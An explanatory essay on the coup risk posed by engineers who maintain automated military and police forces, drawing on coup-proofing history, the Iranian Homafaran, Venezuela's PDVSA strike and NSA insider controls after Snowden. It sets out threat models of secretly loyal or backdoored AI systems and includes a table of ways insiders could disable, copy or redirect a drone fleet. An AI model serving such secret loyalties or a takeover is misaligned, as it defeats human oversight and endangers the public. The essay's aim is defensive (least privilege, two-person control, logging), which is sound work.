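# Vetting and controlling the engineers who maintain automated military and police forces

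## Why the people who maintain automated forces matter to a coup

An automated security force is a military or police force in which machines and software do much of the surveillance, patrol or fighting. "Engineers" here means everyone who builds, updates, configures, repairs or administers such a force, whether they work for the state or a contractor. They control which software the machines run and whose orders that software accepts. An engineer who misused this control could stop part of the force or put it under someone else's command. Governments already guard against misuse by insiders (people with authorised access) through background investigations, continuous record checks, rules that a sensitive action needs two people, and review of software before it reaches a machine. Whether those measures could also stop engineers from helping to overthrow a government is a newer question.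 The natural starting point is the older literature on how rulers stopped their own officers from doing so.

### What a coup needs

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually with the help or consent of its armed forces. In his 1969 handbook on how to stage one, Edward Luttwak wrote that the plotters first infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and then use it to cut the government off from the rest.

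Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* explains why a small part of an army can be enough to carry out a coup. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, summarised the explanation in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. Soldiers mostly do not want to shoot each other, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters try to influence that guess. They take the radio station and announce, in measured terms, that the generals are with them, or they call the senior commanders into a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and see that nobody objects. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that two thirds of an army ought to beat one third. Davidson answered that this holds only if the two thirds know that they agree, and that a tenth of the army can win while the others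 wait to see what happens.

Coup plotters need a few armed people to obey them and many more people to do nothing. They can lose that obedience or inaction, sometimes after they have taken power. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where military rulers faced such wide dissatisfaction that they handed power back. A leader already in office can attempt a slower version, the self-coup, by removing the legal limits on his or her power. This also requires officials who cooperate, and at some point it may require soldiers.

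### How rulers secured their officers

Coup-proofing refers to the measures a government takes to make its own armed forces unwilling or unable to overthrow it. The classic study, *Coup-Proofing* (1999) by James Quinlivan, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compares Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups before Hafez al-Asad took power in 1970, and he was still in power when Quinlivan wrote.

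Loyal appointments come first on Quinlivan's list. The three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects, and had little choice but to recruit more widely for everything else. He calculated that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 or so younger men in the lower ranks of one division, even if every man between 20 and 39 serves. Iraq's Republican Guard began the war with Iran as a single brigade with many men from Saddam Hussein's home town, but it grew to twenty-eight brigades, too many for the inner circle to fill.

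Rulers have used purges to remove officers they did not trust. After its 1968 coup in Iraq, the Baath party expelled suspect men from the army and made party members regular officers in their place. Saddam later used party files on tribal ties to move people whose loyalty he doubted away from power. Many governments also rotate commanders between posts so that none builds a personal following, though rotation is not among Quinlivan's elements of coup-proofing.

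Rulers also use rival forces, a method that scholars call counterbalancing. Powell (2017) describes vulnerable leaders building up "mutually suspicious" military organisations, and Ülgül and Demir, in a study of Turkey, list border guards, secret police and bodyguard units among the usual counterweights. According to Quinlivan, a rival force can work without being able to win a civil war, but it must be near the capital, carry the same kind of weapons as the army, and report to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry. The rival force can also become a threat to the ruler. In early 1984, when Asad was ill, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, which was meant to prevent coups. Asad brought other special units into the city to face it, and Rifaat backed down after about a month.

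Regimes also avoid relying on one guardian when they spy on officers. Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly pulled off a coup in June 1973, and afterwards the regime multiplied its agencies, which watched the army and one another. The last two elements are money, which pays for all the others, and technical training. Quinlivan argues that training helps control an army because skilled officers see how much force a coup would take, so they want more units and more detailed plans, and each extra conspirator or message makes discovery more likely. He also mentions a control on machines. The Saudi air force often restricted fuel on training flights, which limited how far a pilot could go.

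The evidence that coup-proofing works is decent but mixed. Powell cites several studies from 1999 to 2017 that found rival forces make coups less likely. According to *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which draws on Middle Eastern and North African coups from 1950 to 2013, the measures end cascades of coups and give rulers more time, but the underlying risk stays high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best method depends on whether senior or lower-ranking officers are plotting, and Ülgül and Demir concluded that Turkey needed several methods at once.

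Guarding against coups also reduces an army's fighting power. In the 1973 war, Syria kept its new T-62 tanks out of the divisions that made the first assault, then used them up in desperate attempts to break through. By his own account, Iraq's chief of staff did not know in 1990 that the Republican Guard was invading Kuwait.

### The argument that automation removes the people who might refuse

All of these methods take for granted that armed force comes from large numbers of people, any of whom might disobey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would end that condition. Even dictators today rely on soldiers and officials, they write, and human reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Replace the soldiers with machines and a would-be ruler no longer has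 to persuade them. He or she has to control the machines. The three authors name three risk factors:

- Singular loyalties: the AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. In the authors' military example, tension with a rival state is rising and the head of state insists that the new robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and never settle which comes first.
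- Secret loyalties: a system appears to serve the army while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it.
- Exclusive access: a few people hold far stronger AI than everyone else for weapons design, strategy or hacking. They could use it to break into an automated army, or to build a private one in secret.

Of the routes to a coup, only a secret private army works without automated forces already in service. None of them requires control of the whole military, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

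*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with one that a few "individuals with privileged access" might run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over an automated military: political subversion, backdoors (hidden ways in), instructions that insiders insert, and cyber-attack. The people behind a takeover might be foreign enemies, staff of the companies that build the force, or those already in office.

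The Forethought report is mainly about heads of state, generals and the chiefs of AI companies. Engineers matter because somebody has to build loyalty into the machines, and a leader without the skills needs their cooperation. On AXRP, Davidson thought that the technical people in procurement who set up the software were better placed to do this than officers who direct the machines in real time. Once machines replace soldiers, engineers may be the last sizeable group able to refuse to take part in a coup. They may be replaced too, since in the report's scenarios company heads replace their own engineers with obedient AI systems.

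### How much of this exists

Some weapons can already select and attack targets without a person's decision. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) reports that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes. In 2021, a UN panel reported that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. An August 2025 survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, counts this among the first documented cases. The survey also classes two Russian attack drones now used in combat, the Lancet-3 and the KUB-BLA, as AI-enabled, and cites the US military's Replicator programme, which set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones.

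Armies that run without soldiers are still a forecast. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors wrote that armies designed their AI systems only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for legality, and that these systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a hacker to seize a country with them. That judgement has probably aged faster on what AI can do than on what armies have bought. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) still predicts that commanders will compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper machines and conclude that the machines should replace them. It also raises the question of whether weapons under AI control can leave any room for human disobedience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise describes an automated police force of drones and robots as something a dictator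 could build.

### Objections to the scenario

Davidson himself raises several of the best doubts about whether military AI could be made secretly loyal. Militaries will use hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than a million copies of one robot soldier, and he does not know whether anyone could plant a secret loyalty in all of them. Contractors would review the designs, and military security staff, who already look for Chinese tampering, might find domestic tampering as well. A company that planted a secret loyalty would also risk someone finding it in a stored copy five years later with a better test. These are strong reasons to doubt a plot by a company. They apply much less to a president who openly demands obedience and claims a legal right to it, so a self-coup seems more plausible.

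An automated army might also not be enough to hold power without the public's cooperation. The Ghanaian soldiers gave up power because they could not run the country against its people's wishes, and drones do not run hospitals or collect taxes. Davidson replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who do that work too. That may be right, but it is a much bigger forecast than predicting an automated army.

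One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong forum post that presented the report, feared outside hackers as much as leaders, since a hacker could impersonate a trusted person or alter the training code. Another described a cynical world in which safeguards amount to "installing your own allies" as supervisors. Vetting carries the same risk, because an office that decides who gets access to the machines can pick its friends.

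### What the engineers do, and what they could do

Maintaining an automated force involves seven jobs, though in a small unit one person may hold several. Some engineers write the code and train the models that recognise targets or plan routes. Others test each new version, and others release it to the machines. Someone holds the signing keys. A signed release carries a cryptographic mark that lets a machine refuse any version the key holders have not approved, so whoever has the keys decides which software the machine treats as genuine. System administrators run the servers and networks, and they or a colleague set permissions for who may read, change or command what. Technicians repair the machines.

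What each job allows a dishonest holder to do follows from the work:

| Job | Disable the force | Copy it | Redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and train | Add a fault that stops drones on a signal | Take source code and models | Add a backdoor that accepts a second commander |
| Test | Pass a version that fails | Take the version under test | Tell the writers what the tests look for |
| Release | Send out a broken version, or hold back a fix | Take the finished software | Send out an altered version |
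| Hold signing keys | Refuse to sign, or destroy the key | Copy the key for an outsider | Sign an altered version |
| Administer | Shut down servers or links | Copy whatever the servers hold | Change settings and erase the record |
| Set permissions | Lock commanders out | Open files to an outsider | Give plotters the right to command |
| Repair | Disable drones one by one | Remove a drone or its memory | Load other software by hand |

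Disabling is easier than redirecting or copying because one act can do it and nobody has to be fooled for long. Redirecting is harder because the machines must keep working normally until the coup, and if releases must be signed, an altered version has to get past testers, releasers and key holders who are not in the plot. Copying does no immediate harm, but it lets an outsider study the force for weaknesses at leisure.

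An engineer could ground the drones to stop a coup or to help one, and the physical act would be the same. Researchers at Forethought want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on the AI behaving well. People would still have to hold and maintain that switch.

### An imaginary force

In a hypothetical force, 200 engineers keep 2,000 drones running. Forty write code, ten are system administrators, and the other 150 test, release, install and repair. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real force might need far more engineers or far fewer.

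Suppose the plotters want to control 200 of the 2,000 drones, the tenth that Davidson thought could be enough if the others did nothing. If the 150 maintainers divide the fleet equally, each looks after about 13 drones, so changing 200 by hand takes 15 people. A human force of the same size would take at least 200 people, all willing to obey. One administrator with the right to change settings across the whole fleet could reach all 2,000 drones alone, unless a rule or a colleague prevented it.

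One administrator who refuses to serve a coup could also ground the entire fleet in an evening. The other nine administrators have the same rights and can undo this, so how long the fleet stayed grounded would depend on them.

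## Whether a small technical staff is easier to keep loyal than an officer corps

Replacing soldiers with machines leaves a government with far fewer people to keep loyal. A small security office could interview each of the imaginary force's 200 engineers every year and learn who was in debt, who had missed a promotion and who spent time with the opposition. No office knows an army of 100,000 that well. Loyalty is also cheaper to buy, since a $50,000 annual bonus comes to $10 million for 200 engineers and $500 million for 10,000 officers.

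Engineers also have no troops to order into the street. They usually have no tradition of meddling in politics either, which seems to make a coup less likely. *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (Schahgaldian 1987), a RAND study based mainly on interviews with Iranian exiles, gives "little coup-making experience and tradition" as one reason Iran's professional military was unlikely to move against the clerics.

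A ruler who tried to fill 200 posts with relatives and clansmen, as the Arab regimes in Quinlivan's study did with their key units until the units grew too large, might not find enough people with the skills. A community of 70,000 has about 10,000 men between 20 and 39, and about as many women. If one in 200 of them could write or administer this kind of software, that makes 100 people, half of what the force needs. The ruler would have to hire the rest for their skills.

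### Why each engineer is harder to hold

An officer who loses his commission loses most of what he has, because few other employers want a battalion commander. A good software engineer can find another job within weeks, so the threat of dismissal frightens him less. His ability to leave can also help the ruler, because an unhappy engineer may quit, while an unhappy colonel with nowhere to go may start to plot. But the ruler has less to offer the engineer and less to take away. If the engineer works for a contractor, the ruler does not decide his pay or promotion.

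Technical staff are also slower to replace than officers. An army has many lieutenant colonels and can promote one to a colonel's post the same day, but the only engineer who knows why the update server fails every few weeks may have no deputy.

The biggest difference between a small technical staff and an officer corps is how much one person can do. Suppose that each of 200 engineers has a 1% chance of being disloyal, meaning willing to misuse the machines for someone who wants to overthrow the government. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 200 are loyal is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 87%.

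An army of 10,000 officers with the same 1% would have about a hundred disloyal ones, and practically no chance of having none. Armies live with this, because a disloyal captain can do little until he has persuaded many other people. "At least one" becomes the number to watch only when one person can do the damage. How bad it looks depends on how many people are in that position:

| People who could do the damage alone | Each has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
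|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 administrators | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Administrators and the 40 who write code | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| All 200 engineers | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Vetting that cut each engineer's risk from 1% to 0.1% would lower the 87% to 18%. Without any vetting, arranging the work so that only the ten administrators could do the damage alone would lower it to 10%.

The 1% risk is invented, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. The engineers' risks are also probably not independent, because engineers in one force work under the same managers, on the same pay scale, and can come to resent the same things. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that a shared grievance turns all 200, and otherwise everyone stays loyal. Each engineer's risk is still 1%, but the chance of having at least one disloyal engineer falls from 87% to 1%. If it does happen, however, no loyal colleague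 remains to notice or undo the damage.

### Why officers need company

The same formula applies to plotters in an army, because every recruit might inform. For *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics*, Gasiorowski (2002) interviewed five leaders of the failed Nuzhih plot of July 1980 against Iran's new Islamic government. He counted 700 to 750 participants from the armed forces and police, plus 300 to 400 civilians. About 300 paratroopers were to take an air base near Hamadan, some 50 pilots were to fly from there to bomb Ayatollah Khomeini's house and other targets, and 200 commandos were to seize the television station in Tehran. If each of 725 military plotters has a one in a thousand chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one does is 52%. For the 15 maintainers who could alter a tenth of the imaginary fleet by hand, it is 1.5%, and a lone administrator has no accomplice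 who could inform.

Revolutionary Guards set up a checkpoint at the base on the night of the coup and arrested the paratroopers as they drove up. Nobody has established who talked. According to Iranian accounts, a pilot confessed to a cleric that morning, while the surviving leaders blame two forbidden phone calls to Paris. By either account, one or two people out of a thousand gave the plot away.

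The case also weakens the argument a little. The plotters had been recruiting since 1979. They worked in cells and ran their own background checks, and Gasiorowski is certain that the security forces did not know the essentials of the plot before the last day. Large plots can stay hidden for months, and one by a handful of engineers would be even harder to find.

A lone engineer cannot govern a country, so the more likely danger is a minister, general or company chief who needs to recruit only one or two engineers instead of a thousand officers.

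### The Iranian air force technicians of 1979

The best-known military technicians to turn on a ruler were the Homafaran of the Shah's air force. *Investigating the process of joining the Imperial Army Air Force* (Dadbakhsh, 2023) is the fullest account of them. It appeared in an Iranian journal devoted to the revolution and keeps close to the official view of it. The air force recruited the Homafaran from school graduates in the monarchy's last years to maintain its advanced aircraft. They trained in Iran and then in the United States, where they saw how members of another air force lived. At home, they found that their own air force treated them as second-class staff. A regulation of January 1978 confined them to their trade and barred them from becoming officers.

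The Shah had put more effort into controlling senior officers, who could lead troops, than technicians, who were barred from promotion. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *Civil-Military Relations in Iran*, 60 per cent of the highest-ranking officers in 1972 came from elite Tehran families or had close ties by marriage to families connected with the dynasty. Schahgaldian describes how the Shah moved senior officers between posts, made them report on one another and let the service chiefs communicate only through him or his staff.

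After the Shah left the country on 16 January 1979, the technicians' protests became public. Personnel at several bases marched or refused food. On 26 January about a hundred men set out from the air force headquarters in Tehran, and the march grew to two or three hundred. Dadbakhsh calls it the first organised protest by men in uniform. The protests continued even after the authorities arrested about 50 people in the last days of the month, then another 130 to 150, whom they sent to a garrison at Khash.

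On 8 February a large group went to the Tehran school where Khomeini was staying and saluted him. The newspaper *Kayhan* put a photograph of the salute on its front page. The general staff called the photograph a fake, and *Kayhan* responded by printing a second one taken from another angle. Course notes from Williams College describe the salute as the first large-scale defection of the uprising and a major turning point. The notes also call the men officers, but some were technicians, who could not hold that rank.

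Fighting broke out on 9 February between the Imperial Guard and airmen at Doshan Tappeh, the air force's training base in Tehran. Armed civilians joined the airmen and broke the siege. *Kayhan* reported 16 Homafaran and six civilians dead and 117 people wounded by the next morning. Crowds then attacked barracks and police stations, and on 11 February the army ordered its troops back to their garrisons and the monarchy fell.

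The highest estimate of the technicians' role comes from General Robert Huyser, the American whom Washington had sent to steady the Iranian commanders. In his memoirs, as Dadbakhsh reports, he blamed the fall of the government on the capture of Doshan Tappeh and the surrender of the air force commander. But Huyser had left Tehran on 3 February, before either event. Dadbakhsh claims only that the defection sped up the victory and removed the danger of a military coup to save the regime.

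Work done outside Iran suggests that the army was already falling apart. Roberts (1996), in *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military*, dates the disintegration from the Shah's departure, more than three weeks before the battle. The Shah's generals had never learned to plan together, because he had forbidden it for fear of a coup, and Huyser could not get them to start. Gasiorowski cites an estimate that 60 per cent of the armed forces deserted during the uprising. According to Schahgaldian, the shooting at the base exposed a split and gave the crowds the nerve to attack. The technicians probably determined when and how the monarchy fell, but it is hard to see how the regime would have lasted much longer even without them.

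They also did most of it with rifles, not through their technical work. Their one technical act was at Doshan Tappeh, where personnel refused to arm or service aircraft and helicopters that might attack demonstrators, according to *The Iranian Air Force 1979-1982* (Frantzman, 2005). The refusal could have been decisive if the regime had meant to use those aircraft, but it was relying on soldiers in the streets.

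### What Iran lost with them

Iran's new rulers did not trust the air force that had helped them to power. Frantzman estimates that it lost half its pilots and 15 to 20 per cent of its officers, NCOs and technicians to the purges of 1979 and the turmoil around them. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, President Bani-Sadr persuaded Khomeini to release imprisoned airmen, mostly pilots and technicians. Iran could fly 140 aircraft against Iraq on the second day of the war, but by the spring of 1981 perhaps only 25 were still airworthy.

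Missing technicians explain only part of that. The United States had stopped selling spare parts, and the American specialists had gone home. The National Defense University puts the number of American advisers and technicians under the Shah at 9,000. In chapter 5 of his McNair Paper, Roberts blames logistics problems for a maintenance breakdown that had in effect grounded the air force. *The Post-Revolutionary Purge of Iran's Armed Forces*, a revisionist study, argues that the purge was fairly limited and that the military's decline had other causes.

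The evidence on training is firmer. Schahgaldian found in the mid-1980s that the Iranian regime still had very little ability to train people for the technical branches, where many of the Shah's officers were still serving. The Washington Institute also reports that the air force failed to set up the training it needed for a new generation of specialists. After the war, a new air university only partly filled this gap. A government can dismiss a technician quickly but may still be unable to train a replacement ten years later.

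The clerics also moved technical work to people they trusted. From 1983 the Revolutionary Guards, the force they had built to protect the regime, broke the regular military's monopoly on making and repairing arms. NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026) finds the same division today, after two wars with Israel. The regular army is large enough to defend the country, while the Guards, best known for their missiles and drones, hold the capabilities the regime values most.

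### Venezuela's oil company

Venezuela's government won a dispute with the managers and engineers of the state oil company, PDVSA, over who should run it. PDVSA earned most of the country's export income. In April 2002 President Hugo Chávez dismissed several of its executives on live television. Days later a coup removed him, but loyal troops brought him back after about two days. On 2 December business leaders and the main union federation called a general strike to force him out, and most of PDVSA's managers and technical staff joined it, along with many tanker captains.

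The technicians' stoppage at PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, cut output from around three million barrels a day to a small fraction of that within weeks. Drivers queued for petrol even though the country was a major oil exporter. The economy in the first quarter of 2003 was about a quarter smaller than a year earlier. Intesa, a joint venture with the American contractor SAIC, ran much of PDVSA's computing, and the company struggled to run its own systems without Intesa's staff.

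The strike did not bring down Chávez, who stayed in office until he died in 2013. The army guarded the plants and the ships. Production workers who had stayed on the job restarted wells with help from retired staff and outside contractors, and the government imported fuel in the meantime. The strike faded in early February 2003, and the government dismissed about 18,000 people, by most counts close to half the workforce. Exports recovered within months, but by outside estimates, output stayed below its old level for years. Losing the dismissed workers hurt the country badly, but too late to help the strikers.

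### When technicians decide the outcome

Chávez survived the oil strike because he had loyal armed men who did not depend on the strikers. Soldiers can occupy a refinery and escort retired engineers in to replace strikers. The Shah's last government had little loyal force beyond the Imperial Guard. A government that relies on an automated force could be in a worse position than either, since the engineers who stop work may be the ones who keep that force running. Even a modest number of human police under a separate command would help, because the people and servers that control 2,000 drones may occupy a single building, which a small force could secure.

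Unity among the technicians also matters. PDVSA's strikers left behind thousands of colleagues who knew enough to get the oil moving. If all ten administrators of the imaginary force shared a grievance like that of the Homafaran, the government would have no such colleagues to call on.

An oil strike also takes longer to work than a coup, because a country can draw on its stocks, import fuel and let people queue. The strikers needed Chávez to give up before his government learned to manage without them, but it learned within two months. A coup usually succeeds or fails within days, as the one in April 2002 did, so an engineer who controls the drones has to keep them grounded or obedient only for that long. New engineers would need background checks and months of training before they were any use, so during a coup the government would have only those it had already hired.

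## Finding out who controls the machines and dividing their powers

To ensure that no engineer can do something dangerous alone, a government must first find out which engineers can. Its security staff can list each dangerous act, such as pushing an update to the fleet, changing who may command it, switching off the logs or copying the signing keys, along with everyone who could do it without help. Job titles are a poor guide, because engineers can often do things that nobody meant them to be able to do.

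Suppose that in the imaginary force, six of the 150 maintainers send out updates. Two others grant permissions, and three hold the signing keys, which sit on an ordinary server. Four more work for the manufacturer and share a service account that opens any drone for repair. The inventory would look like this:

| Dangerous act | Whose job it is | Who else could do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push an update | 6 release engineers | 10 administrators, 4 contract technicians |
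| Change permissions | 2 permission officers | 10 administrators |
| Switch off logging | Nobody's | 10 administrators, 4 contract technicians (on the drones) |
| Copy the signing keys | 3 key holders | 10 administrators |

On paper, 11 people have dangerous powers, but in practice 25 do. If each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 22% rather than 10.5%.

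Administrators appear in every row because somebody has to be able to repair each system, and a person who can repair anything on a computer can change anything on it. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this point in *Protecting Against Leakers* (2013) about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Snowden's work required access to many computers and everything on them. An administrator can usually also grant access rights, including to himself, so restrictions that he manages do little to limit him.

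Contract technicians come next because they can use the manufacturer's service account, which gets around the usual checks. The account has to do this so that technicians can fix a drone that no longer accepts normal commands. The manufacturer decides who knows the password, and its staff change with each contract. Snowden was a contractor and, according to The Fiscal Times, one of about 1,000 administrators who helped run the NSA's networks.

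The inventory also has to cover systems that nobody seems to look after. In December 2017 someone complained anonymously to the NSA Office of the Inspector General that some of the agency's working systems had no designated owner, security officer or administrator. The office investigated and concluded that the NSA had no reasonable assurance of proper security oversight for some systems. Someone probably still knows the password to a system without a named administrator, and an inventory based on job lists would miss that person.

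### Giving each engineer fewer powers

The simplest remedy is least privilege, which means giving each engineer only the rights that their work requires. In Schneier's example, the crew of the armoured car can open a cash machine to put money in, but the president of the bank cannot. In the imaginary force, an administrator of the video archive would have no rights on the update server. The signing keys would move from the ordinary server into a sealed device that signs files without revealing the keys.

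Dividing these powers might not shorten the inventory much, because someone must still run the update server and someone else must manage the permissions. But each administrator could then do one dangerous thing instead of four, and redirecting a fleet without anyone noticing requires several of those things.

Least privilege tends to weaken over time because administrators keep rights they no longer need. An administrator who is given extra rights for two weeks to cover for a sick colleague may keep them for years. Least privilege also cannot stop an administrator from reading the files on a machine he runs. One commenter on Schneier's essay suggested encrypting the files and giving only their users the keys, so that administrators could not read them. That helps against copying, but not against an administrator who wants to disable the force, since he can delete a file or shut down a server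 without reading anything.

Time-limited access deals with the leftover rights. An administrator requests access to the update server for two hours, gives a reason, and loses access when the time is up. An engineer who turns against the government then has no standing powers to use whenever he chooses. The weak points are the approver, who may approve every request, and the emergency account. Drones can break down at any hour, so most teams will want one account that works without a request. Plotters would want that account too, so the inventory should list everyone who can open it as able to do everything.

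### Requiring a second person

Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, one engineer writes the software and another releases it. NIST, the US standards institute, includes this safeguard in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). According to NIST's explanation, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the aim is to make abuse harder for anyone acting "without collusion", and the staff who manage access rights should not also manage the audit records. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, recommends the safeguard to stop contracted developers from moving their own code into live systems.

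Dividing powers requires enough people to fill the separate jobs. A field unit with three technicians will give one of them two roles, and the security staff may never hear about it. The NSA's unfilled posts create the same problem in a much larger organisation.

Two-person control requires two authorised people to carry out an action together. For example, two administrators at separate terminals might have to approve any change to the list of commanders. This stops a lone plotter, as long as the second person checks what he is approving. After months of harmless requests from a colleague he likes, he may stop checking. The two may also be plotting together, so NIST suggests rotating the duty, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. NIST also tells organisations to weigh the risk of the rule where public safety may need an immediate response. For example, a police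 force may need to stop drones that are flying into buildings before it can reach a second administrator.

The last remedy is logging, which prevents nothing directly but can expose a plot while it is still being prepared, for instance when somebody tests a new permission a week early. Logs are worthless if the people they record can edit them, so the servers should immediately send each entry to a machine that the administrators do not run. One NIST control, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces, also requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Logs still fail if nobody reads them, and they come too late to stop an act that takes minutes, such as grounding the fleet on the night of a coup.

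### What the NSA did after Snowden

The NSA tried nearly all of these remedies at once after newspapers began publishing Snowden's material in June 2013. He had taken about 1.5 million documents, so the NSA had about as strong a reason to succeed as any agency could have.

The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, announced the most drastic step in August 2013, when he said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90%, from 1,000 to 100, and automate their work. McCallion's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reports that he told a conference in New York that people had been doing things "that machines are probably better at doing". He also proposed that at least two people be present before anyone reached certain data. Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators* adds that the agency had always meant to automate much of this work and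 that the leaks sped it up.

Schneier thought Alexander was right about cutting administrators, though late, because limiting the number of trusted people is the best defence. But if each administrator has a 1% chance of being disloyal, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 only lowers the chance of having at least one disloyal person from practically certain to 63%. One known leaker among about 1,000 administrators might suggest a rate nearer 0.1%, in which case the cut lowers the chance from 63% to 9.5%. That rate is little more than a guess, because nobody counts the disloyal people who never act, and someone who leaks secrets to newspapers is a different kind of insider from someone who would help a general seize power. A commenter on Schneier's essay also warned that sacking nine tenths of the people with access would anger insiders.

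The cut was part of a larger programme. In June 2013 the NSA began work on what became 40 measures called "Secure the Net", and Alexander's successor inherited a June 2015 deadline for finishing them. That month the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress wanted this checked, and in 2016 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General audited the seven measures it thought mattered most for controlling privileged access, which is the power to change a computer system or other people's rights on it. The auditors visited four sites.

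| Measure | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|
| A new model of administration with tiers of access | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove rights that people did not need | Done |
| Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication, an extra check when administrators log in | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
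| Technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents, who may move files on and off classified systems | Not done; the number rose |

The failures in the last two rows began with the inventory. Before the Snowden leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials told the auditors they had worked out the original number from a manually kept spreadsheet, "which they no longer had". The list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials could not produce the figures from before and after the reductions, though the auditors asked repeatedly.

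In the summer of 2013, the agency took privileged access away from a large group of users and made them reapply with a written justification. In early 2014, it made everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent apply afresh. These were sensible steps, and they gave the agency real lists for the first time. But it did not treat all its privileged users this way, and it compared the new lists with old numbers it could not support, then reported the difference as a reduction. The auditors said it should have used the new figures as the starting point for a cut. Instead, the numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents both rose from there.

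The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. Officials had not decided in advance what would count as finishing a measure, and they sometimes wrote the internal report on a measure only after telling others it was complete. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, nearly three years after it began the measures. In its reply, the agency called its progress "a good news story", pointed to the urgency after the leak, and said that no measure could remove all risk. The auditors accepted the points about urgency and remaining risk but did not change their findings.

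*NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who saw two explanations for the missing lists. Either someone at the NSA made them unavailable, perhaps because they were embarrassing, or an enemy destroyed them to hide who else had access. There is no public evidence of sabotage, and a large agency that kept its lists by hand could easily lose them. But the possibility of sabotage matters for an automated force, because a plotter with administrator rights would gain a lot from sabotaging the inventory.

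Other readers of Schneier's blog asked why the NSA needed a spreadsheet when its computers already record who has rights on them. One joked that the agency would now need an administrator to read out who the administrators were, which fairly describes the difficulty. An outside inspector should extract the list directly from the machines and repeat this every few months.

The audit probably makes the NSA look worse than a full review would have, since the auditors chose the riskiest seven measures out of 40 and did not pick their sites at random. Later inspections were not much more favourable. In 2018 the agency's inspector general published its first unclassified report, and Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) summarised the main failings. Five years after Alexander ordered it, the agency still had not properly put two-person control into its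 data centres and equipment rooms. It had 699 open recommendations from the inspector general, 76% of them overdue, though many of these probably had nothing to do with computers. MeriTalk quotes the finding that the NSA "had no authoritative system inventory", without which the agency could not list everyone who controlled its computers.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) contains the most recent assessment. Outside auditors made 13 findings and judged the agency's information security programme ineffective as of 31 May 2025. They blamed managers for not consistently enforcing existing rules. The public summary lists the findings only by broad area, so it does not show whether two-person control has improved.

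A force with 200 engineers should find this easier than the NSA did. One commenter who worked for a defence contractor wrote that his firm could list its administrators "by system, by name, any time". A small force may well be able to do the same if it makes this someone's regular duty.

### What a second approval is worth

If each of the ten administrators has a 1% risk of being disloyal, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 9.6%.

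If every dangerous act requires approval from any two of the ten administrators, a plot needs at least two disloyal administrators, and the chance of that is 0.43%. The force can do better by splitting the ten into two groups of five and requiring one approval from each. The chance that a given group has at least one disloyal member is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, and the chance that both do is 4.9% of 4.9%, or 0.24%. The split helps because two plotters in the same group can't approve an act together, and only 25 of the 45 possible pairs have one person from each group.

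So a rule that costs nothing in software cuts the risk by a factor of 40, although the extra staff to keep both groups on duty are another matter. It depends on the two groups having nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that a political faction recruits in both, so that once there is a plotter in one group there may well be one in the other:

| If the first group has a plotter, chance that the second has one too | Chance that plotters can give both approvals |
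|---|---|
| 4.9% (no connection between the groups) | 0.24% |
| 25% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 4.9% |

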